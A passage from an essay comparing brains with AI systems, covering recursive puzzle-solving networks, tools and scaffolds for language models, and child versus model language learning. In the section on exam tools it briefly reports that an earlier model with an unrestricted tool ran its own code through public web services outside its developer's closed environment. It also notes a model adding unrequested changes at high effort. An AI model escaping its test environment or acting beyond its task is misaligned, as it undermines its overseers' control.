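Restoring the two separate networks doubled the number of weights and made the results five points worse. Averaging the weights over training, a routine engineering technique with no biological motivation, had a larger effect.

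The learning shortcut caused the largest loss. Backpropagation normally traces an error back through every step that contributed to it, but HRM traced it only through the last update of each module, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues also argued that this is closer to how the brain learns, since a synapse probably responds to recent activity nearby rather than to a replay of everything that happened. The mathematical justification assumes that the states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that they usually haven't. TRM traces errors through a full cycle of seven updates. When she put the shortcut back, nearly all of TRM's advantage over HRM disappeared. However, the losses in the table add up to much more than the gap between the two networks, so the effects overlap and we can't assign each feature a share of the improvement.

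TRM kept HRM's practice of updating one state more often than the other. The table therefore shows that the two speeds don't need two separate modules, but not that having two speeds is useless.

### What the brain contributed

Wang and colleagues have a reasonable defence. Feedback that refines a first impression was one of their three ideas from neuroscience, and repeated processing turned out to be the most valuable part of the network. They also gave a biological reason for correcting the network after every round, which is that brain rhythms seem to regulate when the brain learns. HRM still performed slightly better than the transformer of equal size. TRM began as a simplification of HRM, so its design also comes partly from neuroscience, though its designer saw no need to mention the brain.

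But engineers had already reached these ideas by routes other than neuroscience. The Universal Transformer, a design from 2018, also applies the same layers over and over and determines when to stop. Ge and colleagues add that HRM's training closely resembles that of image generators, which learn to turn noise into a picture over several steps.

The brain has been a good source of designs. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small part of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this principle in 1980, and its descendants, convolutional networks, later made computers good at recognising images. Engineers still use them because a detector that works in one corner of a picture also works in the others, so the network can reuse it and needs far fewer weights. This explanation holds whether or not the design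 came from the brain.

Where an idea came from and why it works are separate questions. HRM's developers took at least four features from the brain, but only ablation could show which were worth keeping. Repetition helped a great deal, the two modules helped slightly or not at all, and the learning rule made performance worse. The fourth feature was the ability to stop early, which the developers compared to how people switch between quick and deliberate thinking. ARC Prize found that it changed the score by only a few points compared with always running 16 rounds.

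### Slow and fast processing in later work

Several groups re-examined HRM's fast and slow modules in 2026. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a transformer that repeatedly updates a single state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. They also tested whether HRM's slow module plans while its fast module works out the details. On Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Freezing it after the first round lowered the share of correct squares by 9 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. On mazes, the fast state held the developing route. Replacing it partway through with the fast state from a different maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, but replacing the slow state had little effect until the final round. The modules therefore have no fixed roles, and the slow one can be described as a planner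 only on some tasks.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and shared modules with the same total number of weights. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting a simple grid simulation, while shared ones did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. The researchers got much larger gains from keeping each update small and carefully choosing how far back to trace errors. Their network, with 13.6 million weights, reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2.

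The best evidence for different speeds comes from a network that has neither two modules nor two states. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, gave it one state *s*, and after each step mixed in the new output *o*:

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* × *o*

The rate *a* differs from one part of the state to another. Parts with a rate of 1 keep only the latest output. In parts with a rate of 1/49, each output makes up about 2% of the new state, and more than half of that contribution remains 30 steps later. The network reads its answer only from the half of the state that changes more slowly.

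This network solved 91.2% of the Sudokus with a range of speeds, 81.9% with a single slow speed, and 55.0% with no averaging. Using different speeds therefore added about nine points, which partly supports the original idea from the brain, but the reason seems to have little to do with planning. Without averaging, the network got more than 99% of its training puzzles right, so it had largely memorised them. Memorising is harder when the answer can change only slowly. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, moved further from biology and used the mathematics of stable states to make the network settle on an answer. Their network solved 93.7% with 5 million weights, and 85.4% with only 260,000.

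HRM's developers have also applied its two modules to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on questions and answers for about $1,500. On a set of school mathematics problems, an ordinary transformer that had used the same amount of computation scored 48%. Training it to predict only the answers, and letting it read each question in both directions, raised the score to 75%. Switching to the HRM design raised it to 85%. Most of the gain came from the training method, but the design still added a substantial ten points. A TRM of the same size trained unstably and scored 68%, although the developers had halved its repetitions to keep the computation equal. At this scale, two separate modules may be better than one shared network, the opposite of the result on Sudoku. This result would be more convincing if someone other than HRM's developers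 had found it.

*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) provides some independent support. A language model that repeated one block at a single speed got stuck at an average error of 7.6, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 2,000. A two-speed model reached 4.18, or about 1 in 65. But the looped transformers in the HRM-Text comparison also repeat at a single speed and trained well, so Han's single-speed model may have failed for some other reason. An ordinary transformer also did slightly better than the two-speed model when both used the same settings.

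### How far the puzzle results reach

These ablations undermine a common kind of argument, that if a network works well and resembles the brain, it must work well because of the resemblance. They did not test neural hardware, because they changed only cognitive architecture, training and data, and every version ran on the same kind of chip. HRM also copied the brain only very loosely. It has two transformers in place of a whole hierarchy of regions, and nothing that resembles a synapse or a neurotransmitter, so someone who thinks those details matter can fairly reply that HRM never included them. The small effect of its slow module also doesn't show whether people could think equally well if all of their cortex worked at one speed.

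The small amount of training data also limits what the results show. With only 1,000 Sudokus to train on, the main danger is that a network memorises them, and a design can outperform others simply by making that difficult. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made TRM worse, whereas larger language models generally do better if they have enough text to learn from. The features that matter in a tiny network may differ from those that matter in a large one, as TRM's trouble with language suggests.

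The networks are also very narrow. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) added random noise to TRM, ran it 100 times on each puzzle and kept the attempt that the network rated most likely to be correct. This version solved 91% of a set of pencil puzzles, while the best language model solved 35% when it had to answer directly. But TRM had trained on thousands of puzzles of the same types and can do nothing else, while the language model could also have explained the rules or translated them into French. Some researchers think that remembering things over months or learning from conversation will require something more like a brain, but a network like this can't be tested on either.

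These networks can fail in ways that a person would not, even within their speciality. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can get a Sudoku wrong when only one square is empty, because it tends to settle on the first stable answer it reaches, even if that answer is wrong. They raised its score on Sudoku-Extreme from about 55% to 96.9% by making it try from several starting points, among other changes, none of which made the network more like a brain.

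## One language model with and without working notes, memory and tools

Large language models also do better when they can try a problem several times, write out their working, or use files, web search and calculators. None of these aids changes the model's weights. If a model scores higher with an aid than without it, neither further training nor a different kind of chip can explain the gain. The comparison resembles the one with spools of thread, in which the same people matched quantities with and without the use of number words. The comparison with models is less well controlled, because most aids also make the computer do more work.

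### Written working

A model that answers at once can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence. GPT-J's 28 layers run one after another, and it must answer after the last one, however hard the question is. Some problems need more steps. Suppose someone lines up five cups and makes 200 swaps, switching two cups each time. A person would find the final order by following the swaps one by one, because the effect of each swap depends on the earlier ones. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer answering in one pass belongs to a class of computations with a fixed depth. If a standard assumption in complexity theory is right, nothing in that class can track the cups through ever longer lists of swaps.

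Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The model runs the text through all 28 layers again for each new token, so writing 100 tokens allows up to 2,800 layers of processing in a row. If the model writes down the new order after each swap, each step is easy. A result can get from the last layer back to the first only as a written token, so the model has to write down its intermediate results.

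In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested whether writing out the working helps language models solve school word problems. Their model PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems after seeing samples with only the answers, and 56.9% after seeing samples that included the working. They also had models write a row of dots as long as the necessary equation before answering, which gives extra computation but no intermediate results, and this hardly helped.

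### Files, calculators and repeated attempts

The text that serves as a model's working memory has a maximum length. On a long task, a scaffold can let the model save notes in a file and read them later. The scaffold can also search a collection of documents and paste the relevant passages into the text, where attention processes them like any other words. Another method is compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the text.

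A calculator works in a similar way. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text. This prevents errors in calculation, such as the roughly one in five two-digit sums that GPT-J gets wrong. But the model still has to work out what to calculate. When Wei and colleagues added a calculator to PaLM's written working, its score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so most of its remaining mistakes were not arithmetic errors.

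Repeated attempts help with software as they do with proofs, because automatic tests can pick out a good one. Without such tests, the scaffold can take the most common answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of 25 lowers its accuracy to 15%. Real wrong answers are usually more scattered, which makes voting more useful. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues raised PaLM's score on the same word problems from 56.5% to 74.4% by having it solve each one 40 times.

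### Exam questions, charts and machine parts

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, and even specialists find them hard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, reports 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. The tools were web search, a program for opening web pages, and the ability to run code. The model could write out its reasoning in both conditions, so the four-point difference measures only what the tools added.

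A model with web access might find the exam answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model look for copied answers, and marked those answers wrong. It also restricted which pages the model could open. In earlier tests, a model with an unrestricted tool had been able to run its own code through public web services, outside Anthropic's closed environment.

The exam's writers chose questions that a quick web search would not answer, which may be why the tools added so little. Fable 5.2 with tools beat Fable 5.1 with tools by nine points, more than twice the gain that Fable 5.1 got from tools.

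Tools matter far more for reading charts and designing machine parts. The chart test has 100 tasks on specialised charts, such as the wind roses that meteorologists use. In the design test, the model gets pictures of a part and writes a program that draws it. The score is the volume the drawn part and the real one share, divided by the volume the two fill together, so a perfect copy scores 1.

| Test | Claude Opus 5, without → with tools | Claude Fable 5, without → with tools | Claude Fable 5.1, without → with tools |
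|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56.6% → 63.6% | 57.8% → 63.8% | 60.9% → 65.0% |
| Reading charts | 29.6% → 83.0% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 42.6% → 86.2% |
| Drawing machine parts | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.437 → 0.843 |

The models could crop images of charts and write code to analyse them. They could also draw their attempt at a machine part, look at it and correct it. Both tools make up for unreliable perception. Tools raised the model's score on recent research mathematics only slightly, from an already high 91.3% to 93.9%.

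The chart tools also narrowed the gap between the three models' scores from 13 points to about three. A good tool can therefore hide large differences between networks. On machine parts, tools instead revealed a difference. Opus 5 and Fable 5 did about equally well without tools, but with tools Opus 5 did much better than Fable 5. Scores without tools don't measure how well a model can use them.

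### Remembering the last move

In March 2026 ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-3, a successor to its grid puzzles. The player gets small two-dimensional games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. People can solve every game, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The leading AI systems scored below 1% when it came out.

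OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the official scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

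OpenAI changed both settings to keep the model's reasoning and compact the history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only about a sixth as much, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the improvement. The new settings contained no information about the games. They changed how the system stored and reused what it had worked out, which is a change in cognitive architecture.

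OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. But a standard setup can still favour some models, because a model trained to build on its earlier reasoning loses more when a scaffold deletes that reasoning.

ARC Prize later made a similar comparison with the newer GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold (or "harness"), which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter scaffold, which preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations. Notes were evidently a poor substitute for the full reasoning,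 perhaps because a player who doesn't yet know the rules can't tell which observations will matter later.

The gap is even larger for Claude Opus 5, but the evidence is weaker. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an official score of 30.2%. The same model scored 99.95% with Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, in a test run by the toolkit's developers. They wanted to promote their product, and the two tests may have used different games and settings.

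Scaffolds usually combine several aids, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, acknowledges this problem with an earlier agent for the same games. That agent wrote a program that imitated the game, simplified the program from time to time and checked it against past moves, so its score could not show which of these steps mattered. OpenAI's comparison has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it gives no separate scores for keeping the reasoning and for compaction.

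### Long software tasks

On long tasks, a scaffold can also divide the work among several copies of a model. Anthropic tested this with Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild a program from its manual and a compiled copy, without seeing the source code. The programs range from small utilities to large systems such as the database SQLite. Hidden tests check whether the new program behaves like the original.

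Anthropic compared three arrangements on 166 of these tasks: a single copy working alone, five equal copies that exchanged messages and shared code, and a lead copy that could recruit any number of helpers. The team of five took half as long as the single copy to pass an average of 60% of the hidden tests. The lead copy with helpers was slower than the team but ended with the highest score.

The teams were faster but used more tokens to reach the same score. Five copies of one network have all learned the same things, so a team of them has no wider knowledge than one copy. It can do more at once, and each member has its own working memory of up to a million tokens. (Safety filters sometimes passed a step to Opus 5, but this affected fewer than 1% of steps.)

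More reasoning doesn't always produce a better result. Users can set a model's effort, which controls how much it reasons before it finishes. FrontierCode tests whether a model's change to an open-source program is good enough for the maintainers to accept. Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher settings its code passed more correctness tests, but it sometimes added small changes that nobody had asked for, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. Under the benchmark's rules, any change outside the task counts as a failure, even a helpful one.

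Fable 5.2 shows a similar drop on a newer version of the test. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports 49.1% at the second-highest setting, for $14.19 per task, and 45.7% at the highest, for $44.70. A comparison in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) suggests that extra computation can still partly substitute for a better network. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort nearly matched Fable 5.2's score at high effort, but it cost $12.82 per task, compared with $6.72 for Fable 5.2, even though its tokens cost half as much.

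### What a scaffold can't supply

Good memory doesn't help a model much if it can't work out the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 passed the first level of one game by luck, with a wrong idea of what its actions did. The next level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus settled on clicking each target to fill it and never recovered. Better notes would have preserved that mistake. In another game, Opus discovered the correct rule and then drifted into invented ones about punching holes, and better notes might have helped there.

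Opus 4.7's official score was 0.18%. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that it reached 5.2% with a scaffold called OpenClaw, though possibly on a different set of games. That is many times higher but still very low. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026 that scored 89% on the original grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that every ARC-AGI-3 result uses either the Standard scaffold or the Provider Adapter. Using the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 22 times as high as Haiku, so a worse scaffold can't explain Haiku's low score.

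Writing out reasoning also helps only above a certain threshold. In the 2022 experiments at Google, models with fewer than about ten billion weights did no better when they wrote out their reasoning, and some did worse. They produced fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. Later small models reason much better because developers trained them on good examples, so the threshold depends on training as well as size.

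A scaffold can also contain the solution, or a large part of it. One scaffold, which researchers built with a few of the public ARC-AGI-3 games in mind, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. If a scaffold's designers already know what kind of rule to look for, some of the ability is theirs. The settings that OpenAI changed are better evidence about the model, because they would work equally well for a game nobody had seen.

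### Whether better models need less help

If networks gradually learn to do what tools did for them, the benefit of tools should shrink, and it has on Humanity's Last Exam. According to figures R&D World (2026) collected from developers, tools added 10.8 points to GPT-5.5's score of 41.4%, 8.1 points to Claude Opus 4.8's 49.8%, and only 4.1 points to Fable 5.1's score.

Better models also have fewer wrong answers left to correct, but this explains only part of the decline. GPT-5.5's gain of 10.8 points equals 18% of the questions it got wrong without tools, while Fable 5.1's gain equals only about 10%. The newer model may already have known many of the facts that the older one had to look up, and searching may not help with the questions it still missed. Developers' tools and rules against cheating also differ, so the trend is only suggestive.

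The benefit of better memory on ARC-AGI-3 has not shrunk in the same way. It was 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for the more capable Astra, although the two comparisons used different games. Training can't teach a network in advance what it will see in a new game, so the software has to store that information somewhere as the game goes on. By contrast, a web search for the boiling point of ethanol becomes unnecessary once the network has learned the number.

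A scaffold seems to help most with a task when the network can do each step but can't keep track of them all. A much weaker network gets the steps wrong, and a much stronger one may not need it.

### When training absorbs an aid

At first, users had to ask language models to write out their working. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to school word problems, and the score of a version of GPT-3 rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Developers now train models to reason in writing before they answer, partly by rewarding correct solutions. OpenAI says its models learn to write private reasoning before each reply or action, and that this reasoning is kept in the history during training, as it is in the company's products.

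This makes it harder to interpret comparisons of the same network with and without an aid. A network that has learned to rely on written reasoning may do worse without it than a network that never had it, just as someone who has always used a satnav may be worse at finding the way without one than someone who has always used a map. The 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained therefore came from both the settings and the training that prepared the network for them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train one network with retained reasoning and another without it, then test both networks under both conditions.

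Training can remove the need to write the steps down. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 to multiply with every step written out, then deleted the steps from its training examples a few at a time. Afterwards, it could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. The same kind of network trained only on answers could not get beyond four digits. Similarly, children who learn on a wooden abacus and later picture one keep using the method without the physical aid.

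A network can still do only a limited number of steps internally, because it has a fixed number of layers. A model that had learned to do the steps for nine-digit numbers internally would need to write them out again for much longer numbers, as an abacus user who can picture four columns needs a real abacus for ten.

### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that an external aid can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if we say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought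 about it, we should also say Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

The argument rests on the principle that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. In the video game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes together. A player can turn a shape on the screen in about a third of a second, including the time to choose the button, but takes about a second to turn it in the imagination. Players often turn the shape on the screen to find out where it fits, much as a language model draws a machine part to see whether it is right.

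Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts what it says and once accepted each entry as true. They thought most people's use of the internet would not meet such conditions. A model's retained reasoning comes close to meeting them, since the model wrote it and it is always there in the text. The web pages that Fable 5.1 searched during an exam do not, because strangers wrote them and the model had to judge whether to believe them.

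Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a close connection to a mind doesn't make something part of it. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature of the room, but only the strip bends. On their view, Otto's notebook similarly affects his thinking without being part of it. They also hold that human memory has features that a notebook lacks. For instance, people remember recent items in a list better than those in the middle, while all the pages of a notebook are equally easy to read.

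A related objection is that results achieved with tools don't show the model's own ability. A pupil who can multiply only with a calculator hasn't learned to multiply. By this standard, Fable 5.1 reads 43% of difficult charts correctly, and the 86% belongs to Fable 5.1 with a cropping tool and a programming language. That seems the right way to describe the results. The objection is less convincing against written working, because the model produces all of it. We say that people can do long division even if they need paper, because they do all the arithmetic themselves.

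Whether the scaffold is part of the mind makes little difference to the question about hardware. GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gain came from a better cognitive architecture if the scaffold is part of the mind, and from a better tool if it isn't. On the middle claim, both matter more than the material once the hardware is good enough. But the scaffold helped Haiku 5.5 little, even though Haiku also runs on computer chips. Haiku's network differs from Astra's in size and training, so what it lacked may be partly learned content and partly the amount of computation used to train and run it.

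## A child and a language model learning a language

Language models learn from far more language than people need. A child hears up to about 100 million words by early adolescence. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. The following year Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about 360,000 times as many as the child's words. Tokens are slightly shorter than English words on average, so counting in words would lower both ratios by roughly a quarter.

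The figure for children is also rough. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts it at about 50 million words by age five, when children already handle grammar much as adults do. Some families talk several times as much as others. Brains also keep learning throughout life, and they run on about as much power as a dim light bulb. Someone who thinks the details of neurons matter for intelligence could reasonably start from these differences in the amount of language needed, lifelong learning and power use.

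### What the word count leaves out

Words are only part of what a child learns from. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, assuming 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres carrying ten bytes a second each. That is nearly 40 times as much data as a language model gets from 15 trillion tokens at two bytes each. But what we see barely changes from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes add little. Blind children provide better evidence of how much sight matters. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in the 1980s that they learn to talk on much the same schedule as sighted children, and even use words like "look" sensibly. So sight can't be the main reason children can learn a language from trillions fewer words than a model.

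Interaction with other people may matter more. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues reported that nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after a dozen play sessions with Mandarin speakers, but not after watching the same speakers on video. A person in the room can follow the baby's gaze and name what the baby is looking at. Still, Tsimane' children learn their language even though, as Bazin and colleagues note, they hear very little speech addressed to them.

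The ratio also makes Llama look worse than it is, because the model learned far more than a child does, including several languages, programming and a good deal of law and chemistry. For a fairer comparison, researchers have to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see how much of the language it learns.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. They can choose their own text or use the organisers' collection. The collection contains 29 million words of transcribed conversations with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million from an encyclopedia in simple English, and about 9 million of other conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings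 of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

The main grammar test has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The sisters of the pilot laugh" and "The sisters of the pilot laughs". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score a little under 90%. According to Bazin and colleagues, the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. It learned partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

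Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. So a model can learn most basic grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears, and it learns mainly other things from the trillions of tokens after that. On tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the entries fell well short of both Llama and people. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score on the 2026 leaderboard for a test of everyday knowledge was 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The circuits that let a model pick up a new pattern from its prompt form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, so the organisers couldn't just ask these small models to do a task.

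The models still fail at some grammar that children master easily. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, to the front and gets "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A rule that moved the first "is" would work for simpler sentences, yet children hardly ever use it. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the sentences that would teach them the right rule, and he concluded from cases like this that they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Models trained on 10 to 50 million words score barely above chance on such questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument. But they don't think the failures prove him right either, and a better general-purpose learner might still succeed.

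The most successful entries have not been the most childlike. Many teams have shown their models simple sentences before complicated ones, as parents tend to do, but this has not helped consistently. A 2024 participant quoted in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* thought, though, that some inspiration from how people acquire language could improve learning. Changes to the network design or the prediction task have worked better. One 2025 winner learned by restoring texts from which a program had removed a varying share of the words. Another trained mostly on the words it was worst at predicting. Among models trained on 100 million words, however, the best 2025 entry averaged 58.4 on the language tests, while GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained for comparison, averaged up to 63.0.

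Speech to children doesn't seem to be especially good training material either. GPT-2 did no better on the grammar test after training on 4.3 million words of it than after training on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues see this as a sign that models and children learn differently. Another possible explanation is that transcripts leave out what makes such speech useful, such as the tone of voice and the object in the speaker's hand.

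*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the model that was leading the track when the paper was submitted. Edman and Fraser raised the average score from the organisers' 38.9 to 50.2. About six of those eleven points came from joining short utterances into longer passages, and almost three came from having another language model, Qwen2.5, shorten and translate the text. Qwen2.5 had itself learned from up to 18 trillion tokens, so their model indirectly got some of the benefit of a huge training set.

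### One child's recordings

Other researchers have tried to include what a child sees. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used video from a camera that a child named Sam sometimes wore between the ages of six and 25 months. They took 600,000 images and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of the footage.

One network turns an image into a vector and another does the same for an utterance. Training pulls the two vectors together if the image and the words came from the same moment, and pushes them apart if they didn't. If *s* is the similarity of a matching pair, the error is

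−log [exp(*s*/τ) / Σ exp(*s*′/τ)]

The sum covers the matching utterance and a batch of mismatched ones, and τ controls how sharply the model has to separate them. No label marks which word in "You need a spoon" refers to the thing in the picture, but over many moments, "spoon" coincides with spoons more often than other words do.

In the main test, the model was given one of 22 words and had to pick the matching image out of four. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the training utterances so that they no longer matched the images, the score fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, did only five points better than Sam's model. But on pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, CLIP scored 99.4% and Sam's model 34.7%. The model had learned from 61 hours of data what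 a ball or a crib looked like in Sam's surroundings, but it needed far more to recognise them reliably elsewhere.

The recordings cover only about 1% of Sam's waking hours, so a model trained on all of those hours might do much better. Brenden Lake, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting". That may be right for a toddler's first nouns, but the study didn't test whether the model could put a sentence together. Vong and Lake have since extended the work to three children in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), using automatic transcription to get seven times as much data.

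### Learning things in the order they happen

Sam's model went through its recordings up to 400 times in shuffled order, while Sam lived through the recorded events once. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on a single pass in chronological order. Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 27.5%, barely above chance.

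Neural networks are bad at learning one thing after another because new learning tends to overwrite old learning. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to do the earlier sums. Shuffling avoids the problem by mixing old and new examples together, but a system that has to learn as it goes can't shuffle in examples it hasn't encountered yet.

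Jiang and colleagues partly solved the problem by training the network on stored moments along with new ones. They also divided the video into events of about three minutes and trained the network to tell the events apart. Accuracy rose to 43.4%. A network trained on stored moments about as often, but without the extra training on images and events, reached 36.4%. The method needed a large store, with room for up to 60% of the video. With a store a fifth that size, the best run scored 38.5% instead of 45%.

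Brains seem to do something similar. When rats sleep, cells in the hippocampus that were active together in a maze become active together again. One long-standing theory is that this replay gradually teaches the cortex new memories without wiping out old ones. Fellous and colleagues contrast this with language models, whose weights stay fixed during use. They add that attempts to keep training such models have damaged what the models had already learned. A scaffold can give a model notes, but the model has to reread them every time, whereas a person who has done a job for a month no longer needs to look most things up.

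### Energy for each word

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a single AI chip on several hundred, but the chip may also do more each second. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy used per word instead. At a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute, a brain uses 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on recent chips generally used less than that.

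The result depends on what one counts. Olin-Ammentorp counts all the energy the brain uses while its owner talks, including the energy for seeing and keeping the body going, because none of this is optional. People write carefully much more slowly than they chat, so each word takes more energy. Someone who writes 500 good words in an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word. A language model may also write thousands of tokens of private reasoning before a short answer, which similarly multiplies the energy it uses for each word of the answer.

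The chips are this efficient only because they serve many people at once. At each step, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to the circuits that do the multiplying, and this costs about the same for one request as for a hundred. The energy per token is roughly

(*mb* + *k*) / *b*

where *b* is the number of requests the chip handles together, *k* is the cost of moving the weights, and *m* is the extra cost of each request. If *k* were 100 times *m*, a token would cost 101*m* for a single user and only 2*m* with 100 users. The brain stores its memories in the same synapses that carry its signals, so it has no weights to move and is just as efficient in a single conversation. Those synapses also hold at least 200 times as much information, by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, as the memory of any of the 170 AI systems in one survey.

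A model's energy use looks worst during training. Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy used to train a model with ten billion weights to what a human body uses in 25 years at 100 watts, about 22 megawatt-hours. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. At the maximum of 700 watts per chip, that is about 1,000 times as much energy.

But the model used only about 5 joules per token. A child's brain, running at 20 watts for twelve years, uses about 75 joules for every word the child hears, although much of that energy goes to other things. So the chips don't use especially much energy per word, and the total is large mainly because the model needs so many words. A learning method that needed fewer words would reduce the total even on the same chips. Engineers can also copy a trained model in minutes, while every child has to learn language from scratch.

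### What evolution may have built in

In a 2019 paper, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals learn quickly because evolution has already given them much of what they need. A foal can walk within hours of birth, far too soon to have learned by trial and error. On this view, training a language model corresponds to evolution and childhood combined, so comparing it with childhood alone is biased against the model.

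Zador also calculated that the genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, at two bits for each of its 3 billion letters. Listing where each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses should go, among 10¹¹ neurons, would take about 37 bits per synapse, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in total, some 600,000 times more than the genome can hold. Genes therefore have to encode compact rules, such as which types of cell connect to which, instead of specifying every connection. Zador suggests that this "genomic bottleneck" favours rules that work in many situations.

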